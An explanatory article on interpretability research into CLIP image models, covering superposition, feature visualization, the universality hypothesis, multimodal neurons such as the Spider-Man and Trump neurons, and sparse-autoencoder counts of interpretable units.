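# Do CLIP image models learn the features researchers expect? Unexpected neurons, missing neurons and feature universality

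## What is a feature in CLIP, and why expect different models to share features?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that match images with text. OpenAI released the first of them in 2021, and other groups have since trained many more in the same way. A CLIP model can sort photographs into categories given only the categories' names. This ability has made its image-processing half a common component of other vision systems, and has made CLIP a popular subject in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks work internally. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found some of the things they expected, failed to find others, and found much that nobody had thought to look for.

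### How CLIP works

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns an image into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They had first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because people can describe the same picture in many ways. Matching whole captions to images is easier, and the image encoder learns much the same things from it.

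Training works on batches of pairs. For a batch of N pairs, the model computes N image vectors and N caption vectors, scales them all to length 1, and compares every image with every caption. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and the similarities come out like this:

| | "dog on the sofa" | "my new car" | "dog at the beach" |
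|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a dog on a sofa | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| photo of a car | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| photo of a dog on a beach | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The right pairs lie on the diagonal. The model multiplies every entry by a learned scaling factor, here 10, so the first row becomes 3, 1 and 2. Raising e to each of these gives 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the right caption gets 20.1 out of 30.2, a probability of 0.67. The loss for that photo is the negative logarithm of this probability, 0.41. The car photo has a loss of 0.12 (probability 0.88) and the beach photo 0.60 (probability 0.55), so the average is 0.38. Repeating the calculation down the columns, to pick an image for each caption, also gives 0.38. Assigning equal probability to all three options would give 1.10. Training then adjusts the weights of both encoders to reduce the loss. In this batch most of the remaining loss comes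 from the two dog photos, and the model can reduce it by encoding the sofa and the beach.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Captions on the web mention people, places, brands, holidays and moods, and it is useful for the model to represent anything that helps distinguish one caption from the 32,767 others. The training objective doesn't specify these features or what individual neurons should do, so researchers have to examine the neurons to find out.

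The trained model can classify images by using its text encoder to turn a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", into a vector, then picking the category whose vector is closest to the image's. The best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

OpenAI built the image encoder in two designs. Five of the original models are ResNets, a type of convolutional network in which each layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter yields one number at each position. Three are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and pass information between the patches over a series of layers. Many more CLIP models have been trained since. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists replications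 on several other datasets and notes that OpenAI's CLIP models were used to filter the two billion pairs in LAION-2B, the public dataset from which many of the OpenCLIP models learned. If an OpenCLIP model and an OpenAI model share a feature, that filtering may be part of the reason.

### Neurons, features and directions

A neuron is one unit in a layer of a network, and its activation is a single number for each image or image position. In a ResNet, each filter counts as one neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for units that something in the network's design singles out, usually a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without such a function, one could rotate all the vectors in a layer and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. The network would behave identically, but every coordinate would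 mean something else. The nonlinearity prevents this and makes features more likely to line up with single units. In a vision transformer, this definition includes the units inside the small fully connected blocks (the MLPs) but excludes the coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

"Feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first was any function of the input, but that includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second was any property that people can understand, but that excludes properties a network represents and people do not yet understand. They tentatively chose the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a serious problem when asking whether models share features,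 because a property that only one model ever represents would not count as a feature, and universality would be true by definition. A looser definition avoids this problem: a feature is a property of the input that a given network represents, in one neuron or in a direction across many, whether or not any other network represents it.

A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Its activation is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its weight. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Most work in the field assumes that networks store features as directions. The assumption has been useful, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, acknowledges that it has had little testing and that some features may be higher-dimensional shapes rather than single directions.

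Researchers describe features as directions largely because features often don't have their own neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*). Images made to strongly activate this neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, so it isn't responding to a subtle shape that cats and cars share.

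The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could store three features: dogs, cars and written text. A dog sets the two activations to (1, 0), a car sets them to (0, 1), and text sets them to (0.7, 0.7). Both neurons are polysemantic, since each responds to text as well as to dogs or cars. A later layer reads each feature along its own direction, subtracts 0.7, and sets anything negative to zero. For an image with only text, the raw readings are 0.7 for dog, 0.7 for car and 0.98 for text, so only text remains after the subtraction. For an image with only a dog, they are 1, 0 and 0.7, so only dog remains. But if a dog and a car appear together without text, the activations are (1, 1) and the raw reading for text is 1.4. The later layer then wrongly registers text, and does so more strongly than it registers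 the dog or the car.

Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and they worked out when a network should put up with it. They trained small networks to squeeze many artificial features through a few dimensions and then rebuild them. For a purely linear network of this kind the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get a full-length direction. The right-hand sum grows as directions overlap, and in a linear network overlap is never worth its cost. A ReLU at the output changes the balance, because interference that pushes a reading below zero then does no harm so long as only one feature is active. Rarity is what makes this common. With five features, two dimensions and features that were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the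 others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposed pairs (the hidden units in these experiments could go negative). At 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon.

A real layer has far more room for this, since a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. But Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their result carries over to real networks. The most suggestive real case is again from InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a neuron that cleanly detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

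### Two ways of looking at a neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron does is to run a large set of images through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look at the ones at the top. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), for example, takes the 20 strongest of 50,000 images for each neuron and has a vision-language model judge whether a single visual feature accounts for all of them. An advantage of this method is that it uses real images. But images that share the feature that activates a neuron tend to share other features too, and 20 images are only 0.04% of the set. In the two-neuron layer above, if no image contained both a dog and text, the strongest images for the first neuron would all show dogs. Images of text, which activate it more weakly, would be further down the list and would be missed.

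Feature visualization generates an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommend it in *Feature Visualization* (2017) because it separates what makes a neuron fire from what merely accompanies the cause. Without constraints, it produces fine-grained patterns that excite the neuron strongly but look like nothing recognizable. The usual remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures, but then one can no longer be sure what came from the neuron and what came from the constraint.

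An optimized image also tends to show only part of what a neuron responds to. In one case, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Optimizing several images at once, with a penalty for resembling each other, produced some images without eyes, but all of them had a fur texture. The dataset images also suggested that the neuron responds to fur texture, and included a spoon close enough to fur in texture and colour to activate it.

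Researchers therefore tend to use the two methods together. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people an optimized image and nine top-activating images for a feature, with heatmaps of where it fired. People then clicked on the spot in a new image where they thought the feature would fire. The features were directions rather than single neurons. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 79.7 for CLIP's features and 86 for those of an ordinary classifier of the same size. People evidently learn a lot from such pictures, though less about CLIP than about the classifier, which has a narrower training task.

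### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* was more than a collection of curious neurons. It proposed a research programme, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, count among the foundations of modern mechanistic interpretability. The programme rested on three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them.
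2. Weights connect features into circuits, such as the one that builds a car detector out of windows and wheels, and people can understand these too.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The third claim is the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They modelled them on three claims about cells that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

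There were reasons to expect universality. Vision models trained on natural photographs reliably develop Gabor filters in their first layer, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be a little odd for models to agree only in the first. There was also earlier evidence. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four copies of one image classifier that differed only in their random starting point, then looked for each neuron's closest match in another copy. The copies were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. In the first layer, the best-matched neurons had correlations close to 1, and the worst-matched about 0.3. Some features appeared in every run and others did not, even with the same design and data.

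*Zoom In* added modest evidence by showing two families of features in four networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). One family detects curves. The other, the high-low frequency detectors, responds to fine detail on one side and coarse pattern on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues also saw such features in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they did not know whether these low-level features were the rule or the exception. They were also cautious about the earlier correlation studies, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector are different features but will fire on many of the same images. Establishing universality properly would require characterizing a feature carefully in one model and then showing that the same feature, not just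 a correlated one, forms in many others.

That evidence also covered only low-level features in convolutional networks. CLIP did not yet exist, and it differs from those classifiers in both training data and objective, so applying the hypothesis to CLIP meant extrapolating beyond the evidence.

Olah and colleagues hoped that a feature first seen in artificial networks might also turn up in an animal, which would be further support for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) has since described mouse neurons that look rather like these detectors. According to the Bernstein Network, a computational neuroscience organisation, the neurons' receptive fields have two parts, each tuned to a different spatial frequency. Andreas Tolias,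 one of the researchers, says in a University of Göttingen release that such signals help separate an object from its background. The resemblance is striking, but it concerns only one low-level feature, and the neurons and the artificial detectors may not represent the same feature even though their descriptions are similar.

"Universality" can also mean several things. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways two networks may be alike. They may give the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, hold the same information, or have individual parts that do the same job. The pictures in *Zoom In* concern the last, which is a demanding standard. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to five language models that differed only in their random start, and found that just 1 to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. Results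 for coarser units are more mixed. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how 162 vision models group images of objects, and found that most contain both widely shared dimensions and ones that few other models share. How universal features are depends on what counts as a feature and which models are compared.

### Four findings that are easy to confuse

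*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied both viewing methods to CLIP the year after *Zoom In*. Its results and those of later studies include different kinds of surprises, which require different evidence.

An *unexpected neuron* is one that responds to something nobody had predicted. OpenAI's summary of the CLIP study mentions neurons that appear to count, and one that responds to signs of digital alteration. Whether a neuron is unexpected depends on what researchers had predicted, and doesn't indicate whether other models have it. For example, high-low frequency detectors puzzled the researchers who found them, yet all four networks compared in *Zoom In* have them.

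A *missing neuron* is one that researchers expected but did not find. CLIP can often recognize that a photo comes from San Francisco, but researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They expected one because CLIP has this ability, but superposition can let a model recognize something without a neuron dedicated to it. The two-neuron layer, for example, has no text neuron but still detects text well, at least when text appears alone. OpenAI guessed that CLIP stores the city as a direction or in some more complicated form.

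*Hidden content* is anything a neuron responds to, or contributes to the output, that its label and strongest images do not show. In such cases, researchers have found and named the neuron, but the name is too narrow. For example, OpenAI reports a "Middle East" neuron that is also associated with terrorism, and an "immigration" neuron that also responds to Latin America.

Finally, a neuron may be present in one model and absent in another. This does not depend on what researchers expect, so it can be measured without knowing what the neuron detects, as Li and colleagues did. The second model may still represent the same feature, however. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six neurons for faces and another only five, in which case one of the six would have no match even though the second network represents faces just as fully. CLIP has a well-known "Spider-Man" neuron,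 which responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero. A second CLIP model without this neuron might still represent Spider-Man as a direction across many neurons, but only a test of such combinations could show this.

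## What did researchers find when they looked through CLIP's neurons, and how often were they surprised?

Two OpenAI researchers, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh, found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that most strongly activated neurons in CLIP. They went on to find many more neurons that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and writing, which they called multimodal neurons. In the resulting study, Goh and colleagues surveyed CLIP's neurons and sorted their descriptions into families, but they published no list of what they had expected to find. The study therefore supports some counts, but not a count of how often the researchers were surprised.

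### The models and the tools

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models. All four were ResNets, so the study did not cover vision transformers. They focused on RN50x4, a mid-sized model with 2,560 neurons in this layer. Feature visualization worked poorly on the largest models, and the researchers could not identify why.

Besides using feature visualization and top-activating images, the researchers drew English words as images of plain text, fed these to the image encoder, and listed the words that activated each neuron most. This method only works on a network that can recognize written words. One neuron fires for yellow things and for the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

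Many of the neurons respond to several kinds of image, and feature visualization tends to show only one kind or a jumble of them all. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. They collected images on the theme and fitted a linear classifier to the activations of an early layer, so that it could tell these images from ordinary ones. They then searched for the image x that maximizes

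f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the early layer's activations, f turns these into the activation of the neuron under study, and w holds the classifier's weights. Using f(g(x)) alone would be ordinary feature visualization. The rest of the formula gives higher scores to images that fit the theme, but it multiplies each early activation by the matching entry of ∇f, which measures how much that activation affects the neuron. Parts of the theme that don't matter to the neuron therefore add little to the score. When Goh and colleagues steered emotion neurons towards faces, the resulting images showed smiles, tears and wide-eyed shock.

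### What the neurons respond to

The researchers arranged selected neurons from the four models into families by hand. They chose each label after looking at hundreds of images and words that activate the neuron. These are most of the families:

| Family | What its neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Regions | A place's name, buildings, clothing, wildlife and script, and often its position on a world map |
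| People | One person's face, drawn likeness and written name |
| Person traits | Gender, age, and facial features such as moustaches |
| Emotions | Expressions, body language and words for one emotion or mood |
| Art styles | The way someone drew, rendered or photographed the image |
| Image features | Ordinary objects, and oddities such as watermarks and bunny ears |
| Typography | Strings of letters, such as the ending "-ing" |
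| Counting | A certain number of copies of the same person or thing |
| Time | Signs of a season, day, month, year or era |
| Colours | Objects of one colour |
| Religions, holidays, brands and fictional universes | Names, symbols and typical objects or characters |

Region neurons cover areas of very different sizes. A Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to bears, moose, conifers and the northern third of a world map, while another neuron covers only the US West Coast. Many region neurons fire for the right part of a map even if the map has no labels.

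CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons. The one for surprise fires for the text "OMG!" and for surprised faces, even when most of the face is covered. English has far more emotion words than CLIP has emotion neurons, but combinations of these neurons represent many of the other emotions. "Bored", for example, corresponds to a relaxation neuron plus a grumpiness neuron.

OpenAI gives the numbers of some of the odder neurons in RN50x4 so that people can look them up in its online catalogue. Neurons 17, 202 and 310 appear to count. Neurons 75, 122 and 587 respond to art styles, and neuron 1640 responds to signs of digital alteration. Goh and colleagues describe a "toxic" neuron, which responds to both hate speech and sexual content. They treat neurons for sensitive topics as a warning sign of possible bias, but point out that this one might also help the model match a hateful image with a caption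 that refutes it.

### Which findings surprised the researchers?

Earlier vision models gave little reason to expect neurons like these. Goh and colleagues show a person detector from InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces in general, but hardly at all to drawn faces or text. A neuron linking Spider-Man's costume to his written name would have been little help to InceptionV1 in sorting photographs into object categories, but it helps CLIP match images to captions. The researchers also looked at a model from the earlier experiments with predicting captions word by word. Its features seemed similar, which suggests that such features come from the captions and not from the matching task. The researchers acknowledged that earlier models might contain multimodal neurons that nobody had noticed.

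Goh and colleagues describe only a few findings as surprising. One is that CLIP still has typographic neurons, which respond to spelling, in this late layer, even though it can link whole words to their meanings. The "-ing" neuron, for example, tends to respond more strongly the fewer letters one would have to change to get "-ing". The researchers suspect that such neurons help with words that CLIP can't fully read.

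The researchers were also surprised by a very small classifier they built on top of CLIP's neurons. It used an average of three neurons for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but the right category was still among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. Some neurons served whole groups of categories. A bird neuron counted towards bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and another counted towards guitars, violin and cello. These groups resemble the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its categories, although nobody had given CLIP that hierarchy.

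The third surprise OpenAI reports is that many of the families resemble neurons that researchers had recorded in the brains of epilepsy patients, including ones for emotions, animals and famous people. The few remaining surprises concern details of how individual neurons behave, such as those for Donald Trump and East Africa.

By contrast, Goh and colleagues call it "perhaps" unsurprising that CLIP has neurons for public figures, because it is hard to caption a photograph of a politician without knowing who it is. They also explain why CLIP would have abstract neurons. They expect a model that processes language to learn features for topics, and for images and captions to match, either the text encoder must give these up or the image encoder must develop its own versions. The explanation is plausible, but they published it along with the discovery, so it's hard to know how many of the neurons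 anyone would have predicted from it beforehand.

### How many of the neurons make sense?

To estimate how many neurons people can understand, Goh and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 from this layer. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable and 9 (18%) polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not yet make sense of the other 3 (6%). CLIP's polysemantic neurons are unusual because they often respond to things that are superficially linked. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

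The researchers give a 95% interval of 64 to 88% for the interpretable share, which matches the standard formula. If a share p of all neurons is interpretable, the share in random samples of n neurons has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.060 for p = 0.76 and n = 50. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value, so the interval is 0.76 ± 0.118, or 64 to 88%. For the polysemantic share, the same formula gives about 7 to 29%.

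For the 3 neurons that the researchers couldn't interpret, the formula gives −1 to 13%, and a negative share is impossible. With so few cases it is better to work directly with the binomial distribution. If the true share is p, the probability of finding three or fewer in a sample of 50 is

(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ + 1,225p²(1 − p)⁴⁸ + 19,600p³(1 − p)⁴⁷

At p = 0.1655, the four terms are 0.0001, 0.0012, 0.0057 and 0.0180, which add up to 0.025. A larger share would make a count this low even less likely, so this is the upper end of the 95% interval. At the lower end, p = 0.0125, the probability of finding three or more is also 0.025. The result of 3 in 50 is therefore compatible with a share of about 1 to 17%, or roughly 30 to 420 neurons in a layer of 2,560.

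These intervals account only for sampling error. They assume that the researchers sampled neurons at random and judged each one correctly, but people can think they understand a feature when they don't. When Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features from six vision models, participants were most confident about those of DINOv2, a model that learns without captions or labels. But people were worst at predicting where in an image DINOv2's features would fire, and their descriptions of those features agreed least.

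A sample of 50 is also of little use for finding rare neurons. If all 50 came from RN50x4, the chance of including one particular neuron, such as the Spider-Man neuron, was 50/2,560, or about 2%. The chance of including at least one of the three counting neurons was about 1 − (2,510/2,560)³, or 6%. To have a 50% chance of including a given neuron, the researchers would have needed to sample half the layer. They found the best-known neurons by browsing and searching, which can show that a neuron exists but not how common neurons of that kind are.

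### Counting the region neurons

Region neurons are the only family whose size Goh and colleagues estimated across the whole layer. They listed geographic words, including places, nationalities and currencies, and checked whether the five written words that activated each neuron most were on the list. All five were on it for 64 neurons (2.5%) in RN50x4, and for between 2 and 4% of neurons in the other CLIP models.

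This misses region neurons whose words are only indirectly related to a place, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. So the researchers also grouped neurons by how many of their five words were geographic, and estimated what fraction of each group was regional. As an invented example, if 200 neurons each had two geographic words and a tenth of those neurons were regional, that group would add 20 to the total. The researchers estimated that about 4% of neurons were regional, or roughly 100 in RN50x4.

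With a looser definition, the figure could be as high as 8%. Much of the difference comes from neurons that are only partly about a place, such as an entrepreneurship neuron that also fires weakly for California. Examining more neurons would not settle whether these count.

### Later counts in vision transformers

Later studies have mostly used vision transformers, which have names like ViT-L/14. The L indicates the model's size, and the 14 is the width of each image patch in pixels. These studies also tend to rely on automatic scores, because nobody can inspect tens of thousands of units by hand.

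*From Colors to Classes* (2025) labeled neurons with CLIP-Dissect, which compares a neuron's activations across a set of images with how well each word on a list fits those images, then picks the best match. The study kept only labels that scored above a threshold, which left an average of 309 CLIP neurons, give or take 13. A neuron can fail because the list has no word for what it detects, so the method probably misses some of the least expected neurons.

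Most other counts concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction has its own unit, called a latent, which ideally stands for a single feature. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 30,000 latents on the last layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. They kept the 17,455 latents that fired at least 20 times and found most had low clarity.

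Clarity is a measure from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). Another model turns a unit's top-activating images into vectors, and clarity is the average cosine similarity between them. In user studies, clarity and related measures correlated above 0.74 with people's judgments. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that its own score agreed well with people's judgments, using 1,000 questions answered by 71 people.

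But a unit can have low clarity and still be easy to understand. Suppose ten of a latent's 20 images show dogs and ten show cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between the groups. There are 90 pairs within groups and 100 between them, so clarity is (90 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 190 = 0.59. A latent for yellow things might fire for taxis, lemons and raincoats, with an average similarity of 0.5. It would score lower than the latent that mixes dogs and cars, even though a person would understand it at once. Many of the neurons in the 2021 study are abstract in this way, so Dreyer and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the 76%.

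Clarity scores also need a baseline. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, averaged clarity over all the images that activate a unit, including those that activate it only weakly. Two published SAEs for CLIP scored 0.519 and 0.521 on ImageNet, but the baseline for the dataset was already 0.485. Qin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models whose 55,296 output units are mostly zero for any given image. These models scored 0.549 and 0.559. Between 86 and 89% of their units were active (activated by at least two images), compared with 41 to 55% of the latents in the older SAEs.

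Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, also report averages. They measured how often two of a unit's top-activating images were more alike than two random images, which should happen about 50% of the time by chance. The average was 65% for the coordinates of CLIP's output vector and 67% for SAE latents. These averages could come from many mediocre units or from a few excellent ones among many poor ones.

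Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, counted latents by their effects instead. They forced a latent to a high value and measured how this changed the probabilities that CLIP gave to a vocabulary of several thousand concepts. A latent that shifts all the probability evenly onto n concepts scores about 1/n. Of 12,000 latents in a late layer of a ViT-B/32, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than about ten concepts. The sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points, much smaller than in the 2021 study. But the test doesn't measure whether people can understand a latent. As Joseph and colleagues acknowledge, one that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally could still score well.

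Colin and colleagues tested how well people understood the features. CLIP's median score was 79.7, using an SAE with 7,680 latents. The researchers tested between 500 and 1,300 features per model, taking the three that mattered most to a classifier's prediction for each of 559 images. A random selection would probably have scored lower, because Dreyer and colleagues found that strongly activated latents, which tend to matter more, are also clearer, with a correlation of 0.75.

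| Study | Units examined | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 neurons, CLIP ResNets | Researchers judged them interpretable | 38 (76%) |
| Dreyer and colleagues | 30,000 latents, ViT-L/14 | Fired at least 20 times | 17,455 (58%), most with low clarity |
| Joseph and colleagues | 12,000 latents, ViT-B/32 | Strong effect on a few concepts | 1,322 (11%) |
| Qin and colleagues | 55,296 units, new sparse ViT-L/14 models | At least two images activated them | 86–89% |
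| Colin and colleagues | 500–1,300 important features per model, ViT-B/16 for CLIP | People predicted where they fire | Median score 79.7 (chance is 50) |

The percentages in the table do not form a trend, because the 76% and the 11% come from different tests on different kinds of units in different kinds of models. Nobody has applied all of these tests to the same set of units.

### Why is there no rate of surprise?

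None of these figures is a rate of unexpected neurons, which would depend heavily on which predictions researchers had written down before looking. Someone who expected only the 1,000 ImageNet categories would count every region neuron in RN50x4 as a surprise. Adding "places" to that list would lower the rate by about 4 percentage points, or by up to 8 on the looser definition. The rate would also depend on how detailed the predictions were. A prediction of "neurons for famous characters" arguably covers the Spider-Man neuron, but not its response to real spiders.

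Dreyer and colleagues come closest to a usable definition of "unexpected". They started with a fixed list of expected concepts, the category names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. For each latent, they scored how well each name fits the images that activate it most, then subtracted the score for an empty caption. A latent counts as unexpected if it activates strongly but no name fits well. They report that a "substantial fraction" of latents were unexpected, but don't give a percentage. Their examples include clip art, computer-game graphics, US states and watermarks.

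This makes surprise measurable, but only relative to that list. Four years earlier, Goh and colleagues had described neurons for regions, watermarks and ways of rendering an image. Anyone who had used their neuron families as the list would have found many of the same latents unsurprising.

The same study also looked for latents that contribute more than expected to a particular prediction. In a ViT-B/16, Dreyer and colleagues first measured how much each latent normally contributes when CLIP correctly recognizes a category. They then looked at images from other categories that also matched the category's name well, and flagged any latent whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. After checking these by hand, they had 232 cases:

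- 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane".
- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat".
- 21 involved text in the image.
- 57 involved misleading visual associations.

These surprises are about how CLIP uses a latent, and the latent itself may be ordinary. It is also unclear what to divide 232 by to get a rate of surprise, since 30,000 latents and 1,000 categories make 30 million possible pairs.

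There is no measured rate of surprise partly because the field is young. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that young sciences are often qualitative and become more quantitative as they mature. Biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. Similarly, researchers could now use the 2021 families as predictions for a new model, draw neurons at random and have people label them without seeing the predictions. If about 10% of neurons fell outside the predicted families, measuring that share to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² = 384 neurons, nearly eight times as many as Goh and colleagues sampled.

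## What do CLIP's neurons contain that their labels leave out, and does the model use it?

A name such as "Spider-Man neuron" usually comes from the images that activate a neuron most strongly. But far more images activate it weakly, and they may show something different. Goh and colleagues examined three neurons over their whole range of activation, and one team member labeled more than 1,500 images by hand to do this. But even a full account of what activates a neuron doesn't show how the neuron affects CLIP's output. Later studies measured such effects, and some changed the model or the image to check that the effects were real.

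### How to plot a neuron's whole range

Goh and colleagues used conditional probability plots, which show what kinds of images produce each level of activation. The procedure is:

1. Divide the range between the neuron's lowest and highest activations into equal intervals.
2. Run images of the kind CLIP trained on through the network until every interval has a fixed number of images. Extreme activations are so rare that this takes millions of images.
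3. Have a person choose categories and sort the images into them without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron.
4. For each interval, plot the percentage of images in each category.

The activations come from just before the ReLU, so they can be negative. Goh and colleagues measure them in standard deviations from zero. Strong activations are much more common than in a normal distribution, and some images produce activations of 30 standard deviations or more.

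These plots show a neuron's precision, which is the percentage of images at a given activation that belong to a category. They don't show its recall, which is the percentage of the category's images that activate the neuron. Suppose a million images include 1,000 of Donald Trump. A neuron's activation is above 30 on 100 images, 92 of which show Trump, and near zero on 900,000 images, 500 of which show Trump. The plot has a tall bar of 92% at the top of the range. Near zero, Trump's share is about 0.06%, which is too small to see, even though the neuron barely activates on half of the Trump images.

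Measuring recall requires starting from the category. Goh and colleagues did this for several public figures by searching for photos of each one giving a speech at a microphone. They removed photos without a clear view of the face, then took the median activation for each person. This method is limited because a search engine may not return typical photos of the person.

### The Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images to study a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to him, including photographs, caricatures and effigies. The neuron also responds to his slogans and campaign hats, and more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The label "Donald Trump" is therefore accurate for the strongest activations, while weaker ones roughly track how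 closely a person is associated with him.

The images with the most negative activations showed musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without looking at their activations. These images reliably gave activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Rainbow flags and photos of King consistently reached −4 or lower, while more general images, such as teenagers raising their fists, were closer to −3. Twenty images are a small sample, but the researchers could not have picked them to fit the pattern.

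Neither top-activating images nor ordinary feature visualization would have revealed the negative response, since both show only what produces strong positive activations. It is less clear how much this response affects CLIP's output. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so activations of −1 and −6 have the same effect on later layers. A rainbow flag can still affect the output by cancelling out evidence for Trump in the same part of an image, but Goh and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

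### The neuron that responds to "Ghana"

The second plot uses more than 400 images and shows a neuron that responds more strongly to "Ghana" than to any other country name. Goh and colleagues call it their East Africa neuron, although Ghana is in West Africa. It activates most strongly for flags, country names, maps, and the names of television networks and mobile phone companies. The images that activate it at medium strength are quite different, and there the neuron seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity.

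Goh and colleagues suggest that this is because every photo of a person contains some weak evidence of where it was taken, whereas a flag is rare but gives strong evidence. They also note that the number of images tends to fall roughly exponentially as activation rises, so medium activations are much more common than strong ones. If the number halved every 3 standard deviations, for example, there would be about 100 times as many images at 10 standard deviations as at 30. The neuron would then respond to people's appearance far more often than to flags, and a label based on the top images would miss most of what activates it.

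Images that activate the neuron negatively include the British flag, the Tesla logo and people who are not of African descent. Many of the strongest negative activations are for military vehicles and handguns. The researchers wondered whether this was because Ghana ranks as more peaceful than most African countries, but they did not test the idea.

The third plot concerns a "mental illness" neuron. The neuron responds most strongly to words such as "depression" and "therapy", and to insults such as "psycho". It responds at low and medium strength to ordinary sadness, including sad faces. Many of the images that push its activation below zero are cheerful, such as photos of pets, travel and sports events.

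### Second roles and conjoined neurons

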